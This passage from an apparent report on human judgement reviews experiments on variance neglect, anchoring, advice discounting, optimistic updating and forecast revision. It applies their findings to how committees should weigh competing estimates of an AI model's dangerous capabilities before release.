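Giving people the sample size seems to help them take account of precision more than giving them a confidence interval does. Vivalt and Coville gave online workers 100 tokens to bid for the results of a new study, which they could use to improve a guess and win a bonus. The studies varied in precision, and the workers saw that precision as a 95% confidence interval, an equivalent 99% interval or an equivalent sample size.

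| How the precision was shown | Average bid for the most precise study | Average bid for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens |
| 99% interval | 24.0 tokens | 18.5 tokens |
| Sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens |
| *What a Bayesian would have bid* | *39.8 tokens* | *4.9 tokens* |

The two bids should have differed by about 35 tokens. They differed by 5 with the 95% intervals and by 11 with sample sizes, so sample sizes helped, but most of the error remained. The workers also bid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information, perhaps because 99% sounds better. Vivalt's blog post *Variance neglect* describes asking people to convert one kind of interval into another, such as a 95% interval into an interquartile range (the middle half of the distribution). Their answers were too wide when the original interval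 was narrow and too narrow when it was wide. Vivalt tentatively concluded that people misunderstand confidence intervals, and that inattention and distrust of the experiment matter less.

An evaluator can write "10 of 40 tasks" next to "14% to 40%" with little extra effort. But if poor prompts lowered the model's score, a large sample can make the test look far more precise than it is.

Vivalt and Coville also tried adding the interquartile range to a question about temperature. People who saw it along with the confidence interval moved about 8 percentage points further towards the new data than people who saw only the confidence interval. It isn't clear that this was an improvement, because respondents in the main experiment already gave new studies too much weight, and the extra detail could make that worse.

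Some aids work by doing the arithmetic for the reader. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal officials, 13% of those invited, for the highest price at which hypothetical programmes would be worth funding. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they changed final outcomes or only intermediate ones. Without an aid, officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly, an elasticity of 0.33. The elasticity rose by 0.26 when they saw two versions of a programme side by side, and by 0.20 when they had a calculator that converted each price into a yearly cost per person helped. With either aid, they valued ten times the impact between three and four times as highly.

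Toma and Bell repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public, whose elasticity was 0.21 without either aid. The side-by-side display raised it by 0.25 and the calculator by 0.17, according to the World Bank blog post *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*. The two aids together roughly doubled the improvement.

These experiments varied the size of a benefit, not the width of a range, so they don't directly show how to reduce variance neglect. An elasticity of 1 isn't necessarily correct either, since officials may have good reasons to value a programme beyond its measured impact. But the calculator added no new information, so the officials must have found the numbers hard to use.

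A similar aid exists for ranges. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (Kim, Kayongo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 4,800 people. Some participants stated their beliefs as a distribution and then read a sentence comparing how much information those beliefs and the new data contained, such as "Your prior beliefs have 2 times more information than the data." Others saw a chart of what a Bayesian with their prior would now believe. When the data came from a sample of 158, both aids brought people closer to Bayesian updating than a standard chart with a shaded interval did. When the sample was 5,208, the benefit seemed to depend on how much people trusted the source. There was also some evidence that just asking people to state their beliefs first improved their updating.

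A release committee could copy this procedure with little effort. Before the second team presents its result, each member would write down a best estimate and a range. The chair would then show each member the estimate that the precision-weighted average implies for them. Members could still disagree with the calculation, but they would have to explain why.

### Pictures of uncertainty

Charts that show a whole distribution generally work better than a bar that shows only the ends of a range. One of the best tested is the quantile dotplot, a stack of dots in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. If there are 20 dots and three lie beyond a threshold, the reader can see that the chance of crossing it is about 15%. In a 2019 study, Kim and colleagues found that animated charts showing one possible result after another brought people closer to Bayesian updating than a static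 picture with no information about error.

In *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a dotplot forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided how to use aid money, in a task based on real decisions about alpaca farmers in Peru. Some also read a statement that the forecaster had low, medium or high confidence in the forecast. People became more cautious when the distribution was wider, and also when the forecaster was less confident.

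This result matters for AI evaluations because an evaluator who doubts the prompts may be able to express that doubt only in words. Padilla and colleagues recommend giving both kinds of information whenever possible. Their experiments showed that people adjusted in the right direction but did not establish whether they adjusted by the right amount. Readers also interpret phrases like "low confidence" in very different ways.

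A good display of uncertainty may lead people to change their beliefs less. *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020) reports a study of how people read charts of correlations. When the data contradicted their beliefs, participants who saw the uncertainty changed those beliefs less than participants who saw a single line. Participants had generally been relying too heavily on the new data, and a cone-shaped display of the uncertainty seems to have led them to give their earlier beliefs more of the weight they deserved. Evaluators therefore shouldn't judge a chart by how much it changes people's beliefs.

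People also pay little attention to an interval's stated confidence level. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, ran three experiments on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, with 1,299 participants in all. In the third, everyone saw the same shaded band, captioned as a 99%, 95%, 50% or 25% confidence interval. Trust stayed high even at 50% and 25%. If the forecast is normally distributed, a band labelled 25% implies a standard deviation about six times as large as the same band labelled 95%.

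Someone could reasonably trust a forecast with an honest 25% interval without believing that the forecast is precise. The first two experiments are more concerning, because participants highly trusted the chart with a 95% interval even though it was the most likely to lead them to predict wrongly whether deaths would rise or fall. Trust in charts with several separate forecasts rose with the number of forecasts, up to between six and nine. This is some reason to plot the separate analyses behind an AI capability range when there are only a few of them.

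### Could readers be right to doubt the ranges?

A reader may ignore a narrow interval because they think it leaves something out. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example suspects that any team's test has a hidden error, with a standard deviation of 4 points, in addition to the error the team reports. The headline's total standard deviation is still 4 points. If the second team reports a standard deviation of 2 points, the reviewer should now move 44% of the way from the headline to the second team's estimate, instead of 80%. If it reports 8 points, the reviewer should move 17% of the way instead of 20%. An observer who took the reported standard deviations at face value would think the reviewer was responding too little to a large difference in width, and would wrongly diagnose variance neglect.

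Doubts like this could explain part of what Kim and colleagues found in 2019. To treat data on 750,000 people like a sample of about 50, a reader would have to suspect a hidden error of roughly 7 percentage points. That is a large error, but surveys and medical records are sometimes off by that much. The 2020 experiment is also consistent with this explanation, because trust in the source seemed to matter there when the sample was large.

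Doubt does not explain the other results well. Hidden error would make λ positive, but Vivalt and Coville found that people treated new studies as *more* precise than stated. In the simplest version of the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants underreacted to strong clues and overreacted to weak ones, even though the design fixed the strength of the clue and left them little to doubt.

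People who attend a workshop on evaluating programmes, and give up a break to answer questions about it, are probably more interested in evidence than most officials, so the results might be too favourable to officials in general. Most of the studies they judged were imaginary, and they received a small gift however well they answered. Vivalt and Coville chose not to reward accuracy because they feared that officials would worry about getting an answer wrong. Their online bidding game did offer rewards, but its participants also responded far too little to differences in precision.

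None of these experiments studied people who review AI models. The closest group is probably the researchers at the development bank workshops, who work with statistical results professionally, and they weighed the intervals no better than anyone else. AI reviewers may know more about how a particular test can fail, which gives them better grounds for widening an interval that seems too narrow. That knowledge seldom justifies treating a wide range as if it were narrow, which would require separate evidence about the model, such as another test with different tasks.

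## Do people cling to the first figure, and does it matter whether the new one is welcome?

A reviewer can read the width of a range correctly and still settle on the wrong estimate. The headline figure may influence them too much because it came first or because their own team produced it. It can keep some influence even after the team withdraws it. Some experiments also suggest that people move further towards a new estimate when they like what it implies.

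### The pull of the first number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reported the classic demonstration of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number seen earlier. Participants watched an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65, even though the number had no bearing on the answer. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

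Anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested thirteen effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten replicated consistently, including anchoring. People who had just read that Chicago had more than 200,000 residents guessed about 1 million on average, while those who had read that it had fewer than 5 million guessed about 3 million. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and it stayed large after a correction for publication bias. The effect was weak or absent when people happened to see a number but did not compare it with anything. So asking at the start of a release meeting whether the new estimate is above or below 20% probably anchors people more than showing a slide with "20%" in the corner.

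According to *Anchoring Revisited*, neither motivation nor expertise protects people from anchoring. A company also can't easily pick reviewers who resist it, because measurements of people's susceptibility are unreliable. Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew this conclusion from more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*.

A headline figure usually deserves some weight, unlike the wheel's number, which should not have affected people's estimates. In the invented example, the reviewer should move a fifth of the way from 20% to 32% if the headline's standard deviation is 4 points, and three fifths of the way if it is 10. An observer who doesn't know the headline's precision can't tell whether a reviewer who moves only to 22.4% is anchoring or adjusting by the right amount.

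*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by making the correct final answer observable. Its 108 participants had recently published in computer science or a related field and had a PhD or were working towards one, so they were closer to AI reviewers than most people in anchoring studies. All of them reviewed the same invented paper for a mock conference. The control group saw an animated chart in which the paper's method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame in which the score rose only to 2.23. After these reviewers had rated the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart and let them revise their ratings.

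The frozen chart lowered the first ratings. On the quality of the paper's evaluation, a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen reviewer from the frozen-chart group 64% of the time, counting ties as half. After the correction, this fell to 49%, where 50% would mean no difference. The overall ratings also showed no sign of anchoring after the correction, though the frozen chart had affected them less initially.

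This result is encouraging, but the reviewers had an easy task. The correction was unambiguous, it completely replaced the first result, and nobody had to admit a misjudgement. A second team's range rarely meets those conditions. With 108 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Still, it is a good reason not to infer anchoring just because reviewers seldom change their minds. Liu and colleagues cite figures from the 2016 NeurIPS machine learning conference, where only about 10% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied, but many of those replies may not have deserved a change.

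Anchoring can distort the new estimate too. Experts who build a range often start from their best guess and adjust outwards, and Tversky and Kahneman argue that they don't adjust far enough. In most of the studies they reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. They also compared two ways of asking people for probabilities. One group named values and gave the true value a 10% chance of lying beyond each one, but it did so 24% of the time. A second group saw such values and estimated the chance that the true value lay beyond them. Events to which this group gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so it was too cautious but more accurate than the first group.

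A reviewer who suspects that a range is too narrow can use both methods. The second team's distribution implies a 16% chance that the true share is above 40%. If the team puts that chance at 30% when asked directly, its range is probably too narrow.

### Trusting one's own estimate too much

Advice discounting is giving another person's estimate less weight than one's own when it deserves as much or more. Psychologists usually study it with the judge–adviser design. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

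(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight a judge gives to advice is how far they move toward it, as a share of the gap between it and their first estimate. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. A reviewer who starts at 20%, hears 32% and settles on 23.6% has given the advice a weight of 0.3. This weight can be compared with k, the share of the gap that a Bayesian would move.

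If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, the right weight is 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and other researchers have typically found an average of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The weight depended mainly on how the experimenters had described the adviser:

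| Description of the adviser | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Suggests low quality, such as a novice | 0.32 |
| Neutral, such as another participant | 0.37 |
| Suggests high quality, such as an expert | 0.48 |

A reviewer who gave the second team's estimate the neutral weight of 0.37 would end up at 24.4%. That moves too far from the headline figure if the headline figure is precise, and not far enough if it is imprecise.

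Averages can also be misleading. If four reviewers in ten ignore the second team's estimate and the other six move halfway towards it, the average weight is 0.3, although nobody moved 30% of the way. Soll and Larrick warned about mixtures like this. A committee chair should check how far each member moved, because a member who ignored the second team needs a different discussion from one who gave it slightly too little weight.

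Track records affect how much weight people give advice, but good and bad records may not matter equally. According to Bailey and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger argued that judges fear bad advice more than they value good advice, and so treat average advisers much like bad ones. The meta-analysis fits this pattern, since an unfavorable description lowered the weight by 5 points from neutral and a favorable one raised it by 11. An evaluator with an ordinary record might therefore get less attention than it deserves. Payment may also affect the weight. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites evidence that people use paid advice more than free advice of the same quality, so a company may listen more closely to a consultant it hired than to an equally good outside critic.

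People may favour their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them but not the reasons behind the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives this explanation alongside anchoring. Not knowing how good the adviser is doesn't seem to fully explain the preference. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants got feedback after every trial, and in one experiment they also knew how their own abilities compared with the adviser's. They gave better advisers more weight but still trusted themselves too much, and on average missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

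The bias seems to be specific to other people's opinions. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that people who revise probabilities in the light of new facts sometimes give their earlier beliefs too much weight and sometimes too little, but people taking advice consistently favour their own view. This suggests that a second team should show reviewers its transcripts and task-by-task results as well as its conclusion, because reviewers who can see the evidence may treat the conclusion less like somebody else's opinion.

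Most judges in these experiments had an anonymous adviser, often on a question such as the distance between two cities. People reviewing AI estimates usually know the second team and can question it, which should help them weigh its estimate. But they may have defended the headline figure in public, which the participants never had to do. The standard design also doesn't cover reviewers from neither team, who have two advisers and no estimate of their own.

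### Figures that outlive their retraction

Sometimes a team withdraws a headline figure altogether, for instance because it finds a bug in its scoring code. People often keep using information after it has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested an explanation for this with 435 adults under 33, recruited online in the UK. Participants read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in a river. One source in the report blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, but a later source said there was no evidence against the company. After each statement, the researchers measured participants' picture of the situation with nine questions about what had happened and what might follow. Forty-five minutes later, participants rated statements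 such as one that the company should take responsibility.

The retraction lowered agreement with the accusation on all nine questions. But the more of the accusation people kept in their understanding of events after the retraction, the more they blamed the company at the end (correlation 0.57). People seem to revise their understanding without fully removing the withdrawn claim, and then reason from what remains of it. Every participant read the accusation, so the experiment is better evidence about what strengthens or weakens its influence than about how large that influence is.

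The researchers described some sources as journalists with a record of accuracy and others as bloggers who had misled readers. If participants read the description first, a credible accuser left more lasting blame and a credible retractor reduced it, by about the same amount. If they read it only afterwards, credibility made no difference. Participants who didn't yet know the accuser's background believed the accusation about as much as those who knew the accuser was credible.

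An evaluator with doubts about a test should therefore state them before giving the score, because a caveat added a week later may have little effect. Earlier experiments reviewed by Hey and colleagues also found that a retraction works better if it offers another explanation, though the retracted claim often keeps some influence. "A bug marked correct answers as wrong, and the corrected figure is 28%" should work better than "please disregard the 20%". The computer scientists who saw the frozen chart got both an explanation and a replacement, and their revised ratings showed no sign of influence from the first version.

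It is unclear how well the waterworks result carries over to a bare number, which gives people less of a story to hold on to than a culprit does. Experiments on probabilities have produced mixed results. Augenblick and colleagues cite one in which people underreacted to strong clues and even more to their retraction, and another in which people overreacted to retractions of certain kinds of information. A headline figure that a newer estimate merely contradicts also differs from a retracted one, because it still deserves some weight.

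### Weak evidence moves people too far

Reviewers should not always move further than feels natural, because people underreact to strong clues but overreact to weak ones, as the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues showed. None of the more than 500 experimental treatments in a survey of 21 earlier papers used a clue that was right less than 60% of the time, so researchers had seen mainly the underreaction.

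An example from Tversky and Kahneman shows the older pattern. An urn holds balls of two colours, two thirds of one and one third of the other. A sample of four red balls and one white makes the odds 8 to 1 that red is the majority colour, and a sample of 12 red and 8 white makes them 16 to 1. Most people think the smaller sample is stronger evidence, and the odds they give are much too cautious for both. But these are strong clues, which should make people 89% and 94% confident.

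Augenblick and colleagues favour the explanation that people can't perceive exactly how informative a clue is, so they treat it as closer to middling strength than it is. Similarly, someone who lifts a parcel and isn't sure of its weight might guess something nearer to the weight of a typical parcel. If this is right, people with noisier perceptions should make bigger errors in both directions, and they did. When participants could buy clues, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. They also responded too little to the number of clues.

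These experiments used clues about two possibilities, not ranges, but the same tendency would lead a reviewer to give too much weight to a single estimate with a wide range and too little to five such independent estimates combined.

Nobody knows how strong each piece of news was in betting and share options, so the researchers needed another test. If someone gives an event probability p, their uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, the expected square of each change in p equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose a reviewer sees a 50% chance that a model is above a threshold, and a test will move this to 60% or 40%. The squared change is 0.01, and the uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.24. By the time the truth is known, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average. If the reviewer overreacted to the same test by moving to 70% or 30%, the total would average 0.29. A company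 could run this check on its own committees if they recorded their probabilities over many questions that eventually got clear answers.

### Do people move further on good news?

The officials and researchers in Vivalt and Coville's experiment revised their estimates more when results were better than they had expected. Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people do the same when predicting their own futures. In experiments of this kind, participants estimate their risk of a misfortune such as cancer or car theft, learn the average person's risk and then estimate their own again. They tend to revise more when the average risk is lower than they thought.

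Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this could be a by-product of the method. Suppose a careful driver thinks that 30% of people will have an accident and that her own odds are half the average, so her risk is about 18%. She then learns that the true average is 25%. This is good news, and she should lower her own risk to about 14%. But if the experimenter compares the 25% with her 18%, the news looks bad and she seems to have moved her estimate the wrong way. People usually think they are safer than average, so mistakes like this can make an unbiased group look optimistic.

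To answer this objection, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, asked 27 people to estimate both the average risk and their own risk of 80 misfortunes. News counted as good only if the average was better than the participant had estimated. They also made up the averages so that the good and bad surprises were about the same size. Participants still changed their estimates by 7.5 points after good news and 6.5 after bad. A Bayesian model with a bias towards good news fitted their answers better than one without it. This is fair evidence that the bias isn't only a by-product, although the sample was small and the difference was about one point.

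The bias may depend on having something personal at stake. In one laboratory experiment, a virtual die selected one of two urns, and participants judged which one it was from the balls drawn. One urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held three blue and five red. For some participants one urn was worth £10 and the other 10p, while for others both were worth 10p. People responded no more strongly to draws that favoured the £10 urn than to draws that favoured the other, and on average their answers were close to those given by Bayes' theorem, though individuals varied a lot. One possible reason the average was so close is that each draw had a 62.5% chance of pointing to the correct urn, which is near the 64% at which Augenblick and colleagues found that people switch from overreacting to underreacting. This would not explain why good and bad news had the same effect.

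Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, asked people in Germany how likely various climate harms were, showed them scientific projections and let them revise their estimates. In the first study, of 109 people, good and bad news had statistically indistinguishable effects. In the second, of 604, good news had a slightly larger effect than bad news, by 0.16 standard deviations. Participants in both studies were mostly young, female and well educated.

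An average can also hide opposite biases. Sunstein and colleagues, in an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, report that people who doubted man-made climate change and opposed an international agreement on emissions revised their beliefs when warming looked milder than expected, but not when it looked worse. People who strongly believed in man-made climate change and favoured an agreement revised their beliefs far more when warming looked worse than when it looked milder. A forecast of severe warming is unpleasant for them, but it supports what they have been saying.

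### What counts as good news about an AI model?

None of these experiments involved AI reviewers, so the following is inference. Suppose the second team reports 32% when everyone has been quoting 20%. The higher figure is bad news for a product team because it could mean a delay and extra safeguards. The same team might welcome a higher score on a test of ordinary coding ability. An outside critic who has called the company reckless may welcome the 32%, as climate campaigners welcome a bad forecast, and may accept it too readily.

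The safety team's position is less clear. Its members presumably hope that the model is safe, but a high figure justifies their work and strengthens their case for more staff. If they produced the 20% themselves, the 32% suggests that their test missed something. I'd guess that this last consideration matters most, because the urn experiment suggests that money alone doesn't produce the bias. A company shouldn't assume that its safety team will lean towards caution on every question.

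Reviewers can check themselves by asking how far they would have moved if the second team had reported 8%, which is as far below the headline as 32% is above it. Someone who would have gone down to 15% but will only go up to 21% should be able to explain the difference. There can be good reasons to treat high and low results differently. Poor prompts usually lower a model's score, for example, so a surprisingly high result may deserve more weight than a surprisingly low one. That argument doesn't justify giving more weight to the low result, as this reviewer would.

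### What helps?

Reviewers who write down their own estimate before they see the headline figure can't anchor on it. They should base the estimate on evidence such as the raw results or the scores of similar models, and give it a range. Kim and colleagues found some evidence in 2020 that people who state their beliefs first update them more closely in line with Bayes' theorem. However, judges in judge–adviser experiments also make an estimate first, and they still discount the advice they then receive. Writing down an estimate may therefore just replace the company's anchor with the reviewer's own. The procedure is safer if the committee treats each recorded estimate as one more piece of evidence and weights it by its precision.

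Telling people about a bias is less promising. Halfway through their second study, Kube and colleagues showed some participants videos about biases in how people judge risk, including part of a talk by Sharot on the preference for good news. The preference shrank during the study across all groups combined, but the videos made no significant difference compared with a clip from the film *Bend It Like Beckham*.

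*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) found better evidence for short training courses that teach forecasters about probability and make them look for information against their own view. Checklists also improved accuracy. Paying forecasters helped on tasks where more effort produces better answers but could hurt on complicated ones. Holding them accountable for their forecasts reduced some biases and amplified others. Forecasters who compete to be the most accurate also have a reason to misreport what they believe, so a company that ranks its reviewers by accuracy could get less honest estimates.

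## Does changing an estimate or admitting uncertainty cost the source trust?

Forecasters commonly worry that people will trust them less if they change a forecast. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) gives an example from western Washington State. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters there warned that destructive winds would arrive that Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm looked much less likely, but the forecasters did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and local and national critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

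An AI evaluator can have the same worry. A team that has published an estimate of 20% may hesitate to change it to 28%, or to admit it was never sure of the 20%, for fear that reviewers will think it incompetent. The worry has some basis. Burgeno cites evidence from Falk and Zimmermann (2017) that people see consistency between two estimates from the same source as a sign of skill, and the US weather agency NOAA treats consistent forecasts as good practice.

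### What smoothing costs

Some forecasters smooth their forecasts, publishing only part of a revision so that the forecast changes gradually. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) quotes Nordhaus (1987) on a forecaster who smoothed because "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy".

Smoothing makes a forecast less accurate. If the evidence supports a best estimate m with variance v, and the forecaster publishes f instead, the expected squared error is

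v + (f − m)²

In the version of the invented example where the headline's standard deviation is 10 points, the two teams' combined results give a best estimate of 27.3% with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. If the first team knows this but publishes 23.7%, about halfway from its old figure of 20%, its typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) grows from 6.2 points to 7.2. The published figure is much more misleading about the 30% threshold. The chance that the true share is 30% or more is 33%, but a reviewer who took 23.7% as the best estimate, with the same standard deviation, would put it at 16%.

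Smoothing also makes revisions predictable, because a team that publishes only half of each revision will usually have to move further in the same direction next time. Burgeno cites evidence that people already expect this. When a snow forecast rises from 4 inches to 6, they expect it to rise again. That expectation is mistaken if the forecaster already uses all the evidence, but smoothing makes it correct. A reader who knew that the team always published half of a revision could double the change to recover the full estimate, but a team that smooths to look steady is unlikely to say so.

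Jumpy forecasts can lower profits even when their errors are no larger than those of steadier ones. Van Belle and colleagues simulated a seller of perishable goods who orders stock three periods ahead and can revise the order twice, paying extra for late additions and a penalty for cancellations. One forecaster's estimates of average demand were off by 4 units, then 2, then 1, always in the same direction. The other's errors were the same size but alternated between too high and too low. The seller earned between 0.8% and 3.5% more with the steadier forecaster, depending on the profit margin and the ordering strategy. The advantage disappeared only if the seller waited for the last forecast before ordering anything.

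A company that starts building safeguards after one estimate and cancels them after the next would face similar costs. But the two forecasters in the simulation were equally accurate at every stage, so the result is a reason to choose the steadier of two equally good methods. It doesn't justify holding back a revision that the evidence supports.

### The snow-forecast experiments

*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020), reprinted in Burgeno's dissertation, tested how much trust a forecast loses when it changes. In three experiments, 692 psychology students advised schools on whether to close for snow. In each trial, they saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, made their decision, learned how much snow fell and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. They were supposed to close a school if they expected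 six inches or more. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for keeping it open in six inches of snow, and they could exchange leftover points for cash.

A forecast counted as consistent if Tuesday's figure matched Monday's, and as accurate if Tuesday's figure matched the snowfall.

| Experiment | Trust lost through inconsistency | Trust lost through inaccuracy | Trust in a changed forecast that proved right | Trust in an unchanged forecast that proved wrong |
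|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

The last two columns matter most to a forecaster choosing between revising and standing firm. Students trusted the changed but correct forecast more in all three experiments, although the difference in the third was small enough to be chance. Distrust also didn't build up much with repetition. Each invented forecasting company was either consistent or inconsistent for six trials in a row, and students' trust showed no clear trend over those trials in nearly every case.

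Inconsistency reduced trust most in the third experiment, the only one in which every change took the forecast across the six-inch line. People may mind a revision more when it reverses the advice, but that can't be the whole explanation. The changed forecasts that proved right were the same in the first and third experiments, yet they reduced trust less than half as much in the first.

Students relied far more on Tuesday's forecast than on Monday's. When the two forecasts differed, an extra inch in Tuesday's raised students' own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by 0.13 inches at most. Monday's figure had much less influence than most anchoring experiments would suggest, probably because the same source had replaced it with a newer one. A change also made students more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, they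 closed schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% of the time if it hadn't.

In a fourth experiment, published in 2023, Burgeno and Joslyn used pairs of forecasts from historical records. Half the participants saw only a single snowfall figure, and the other half also saw the probability of six inches or more. Inaccuracy lowered trust again, though less among people who saw probabilities. This time inconsistency raised trust, especially among people who saw probabilities. Those people also made economically better closure decisions.

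Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the changes alerted people to the uncertainty and led them to decide more cautiously. Caution suited the scoring in the first three experiments, where closing was the better choice whenever the chance of six inches was above one in three.

The forecasts were different too. In the main trials of the first three experiments, half of Tuesday's forecasts were wrong whether or not they had changed, so students could learn nothing about accuracy from a revision. Real forecasts usually improve as the date gets closer, which gives people a reason to value an update. The probabilities in the first experiment were also unreliable. They ranged from 30% to 60%, but six inches fell half the time at every level, and the probabilities had no significant effect on trust. In the fourth experiment, the probabilities matched what happened. Several things changed at once, so it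 is impossible to tell which turned a loss of trust into a gain.

An AI evaluator should lose less trust when it revises its figures if the revisions tend to make them more accurate and reviewers can see that they do. The evaluator could show this by publishing its old and new estimates beside the result of a later, better test.

### When two sources disagree

A source that changes its forecast contradicts itself, whereas Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) studied disagreement between sources by showing people two forecasts of the same storm from different forecasters at the same time. Inaccuracy reduced trust substantially, but disagreement did not. People's own estimates were roughly the average of the two forecasts, and they took precautions more often when the forecasts differed. Burgeno explains that disagreement between sources suggests the situation is uncertain, while a change by one source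 makes people doubt that source.

If AI reviewers behave the same way, they will replace the first team's figure when that team revises it, but average a second team's figure with the first team's. Weighting the two teams' estimates equally would be right only if they were equally precise.

Disagreement among experts looks more harmful outside weather forecasting. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a study in which conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists. Trust fell more when researchers or findings disagreed than when one source changed its guidance, the opposite of what one would expect from the snow studies. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found no study in which reporting disagreement among experts had a positive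 effect. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), the average effect of such disagreement was negative but small, at 0.12 standard deviations.

The difference may arise because people find out within days which snow forecast was right, but may never find out who was right about red meat. AI capability estimates fall somewhere in between, since later tests sometimes show whether they were right, but often only after the release decision.

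The way experts present a disagreement also affects their credibility. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes an experiment on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Sources were seen as less credible when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the question was uncertain. Two evaluation teams could apply this by first stating together what they agree on, such as a range that both find plausible, and then explaining where they differ, but only if they really agree. Gretton and Mastroianni cite evidence that expert consensus can reduce support for a policy among people who already distrust scientists, possibly because it looks like collusion.

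### When the first claim turns out to be wrong

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 UK adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read that the vaccine was "60% effective". Others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

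The two groups had trusted the representative equally after the announcement, so giving a range had not reduced trust at first. The news lowered trust in both groups, but by 0.34 standard deviations more among people who had read the certain announcement. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell more. Giving a range limited these losses even though the range was also wrong, since it did not include 40%.

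The range may not explain the whole effect. The certain announcement also promised that the vaccine would significantly reduce infections and that the government would be able to lift restrictions, while the uncertain one said only that these things would "hopefully" happen or might be possible. People may therefore have been reacting to the broken promise as much as to the wrong number.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns kept the claims the same and varied only the uncertainty. In December 2020, they gave 2,165 UK adults an estimate of how effective or safe a hypothetical vaccine was. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a confidence interval, and some saw both with an explanation of why nobody could give an exact figure. A later update put the true figure at the bad end of the interval.

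The intervals did not at first make people less willing to be vaccinated. The only negative effect was among people who read the longer explanation, which mentioned that side effects might emerge later. They rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen an interval were more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen only the estimate. They were also more likely to say that they had expected the update, which supports the idea that a range helps by preparing people for bad news.

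The benefits were weaker for safety. The estimated rate of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36% of the people who had seen only the first figure said the update was as expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that both numbers may have looked tiny. Reviewers of rare but catastrophic AI risks could easily dismiss a tripling in the same way. The intervals also did little to protect people's beliefs about how safe or effective the vaccine was, and the researchers did not measure whether the intervals protected trust in the source.

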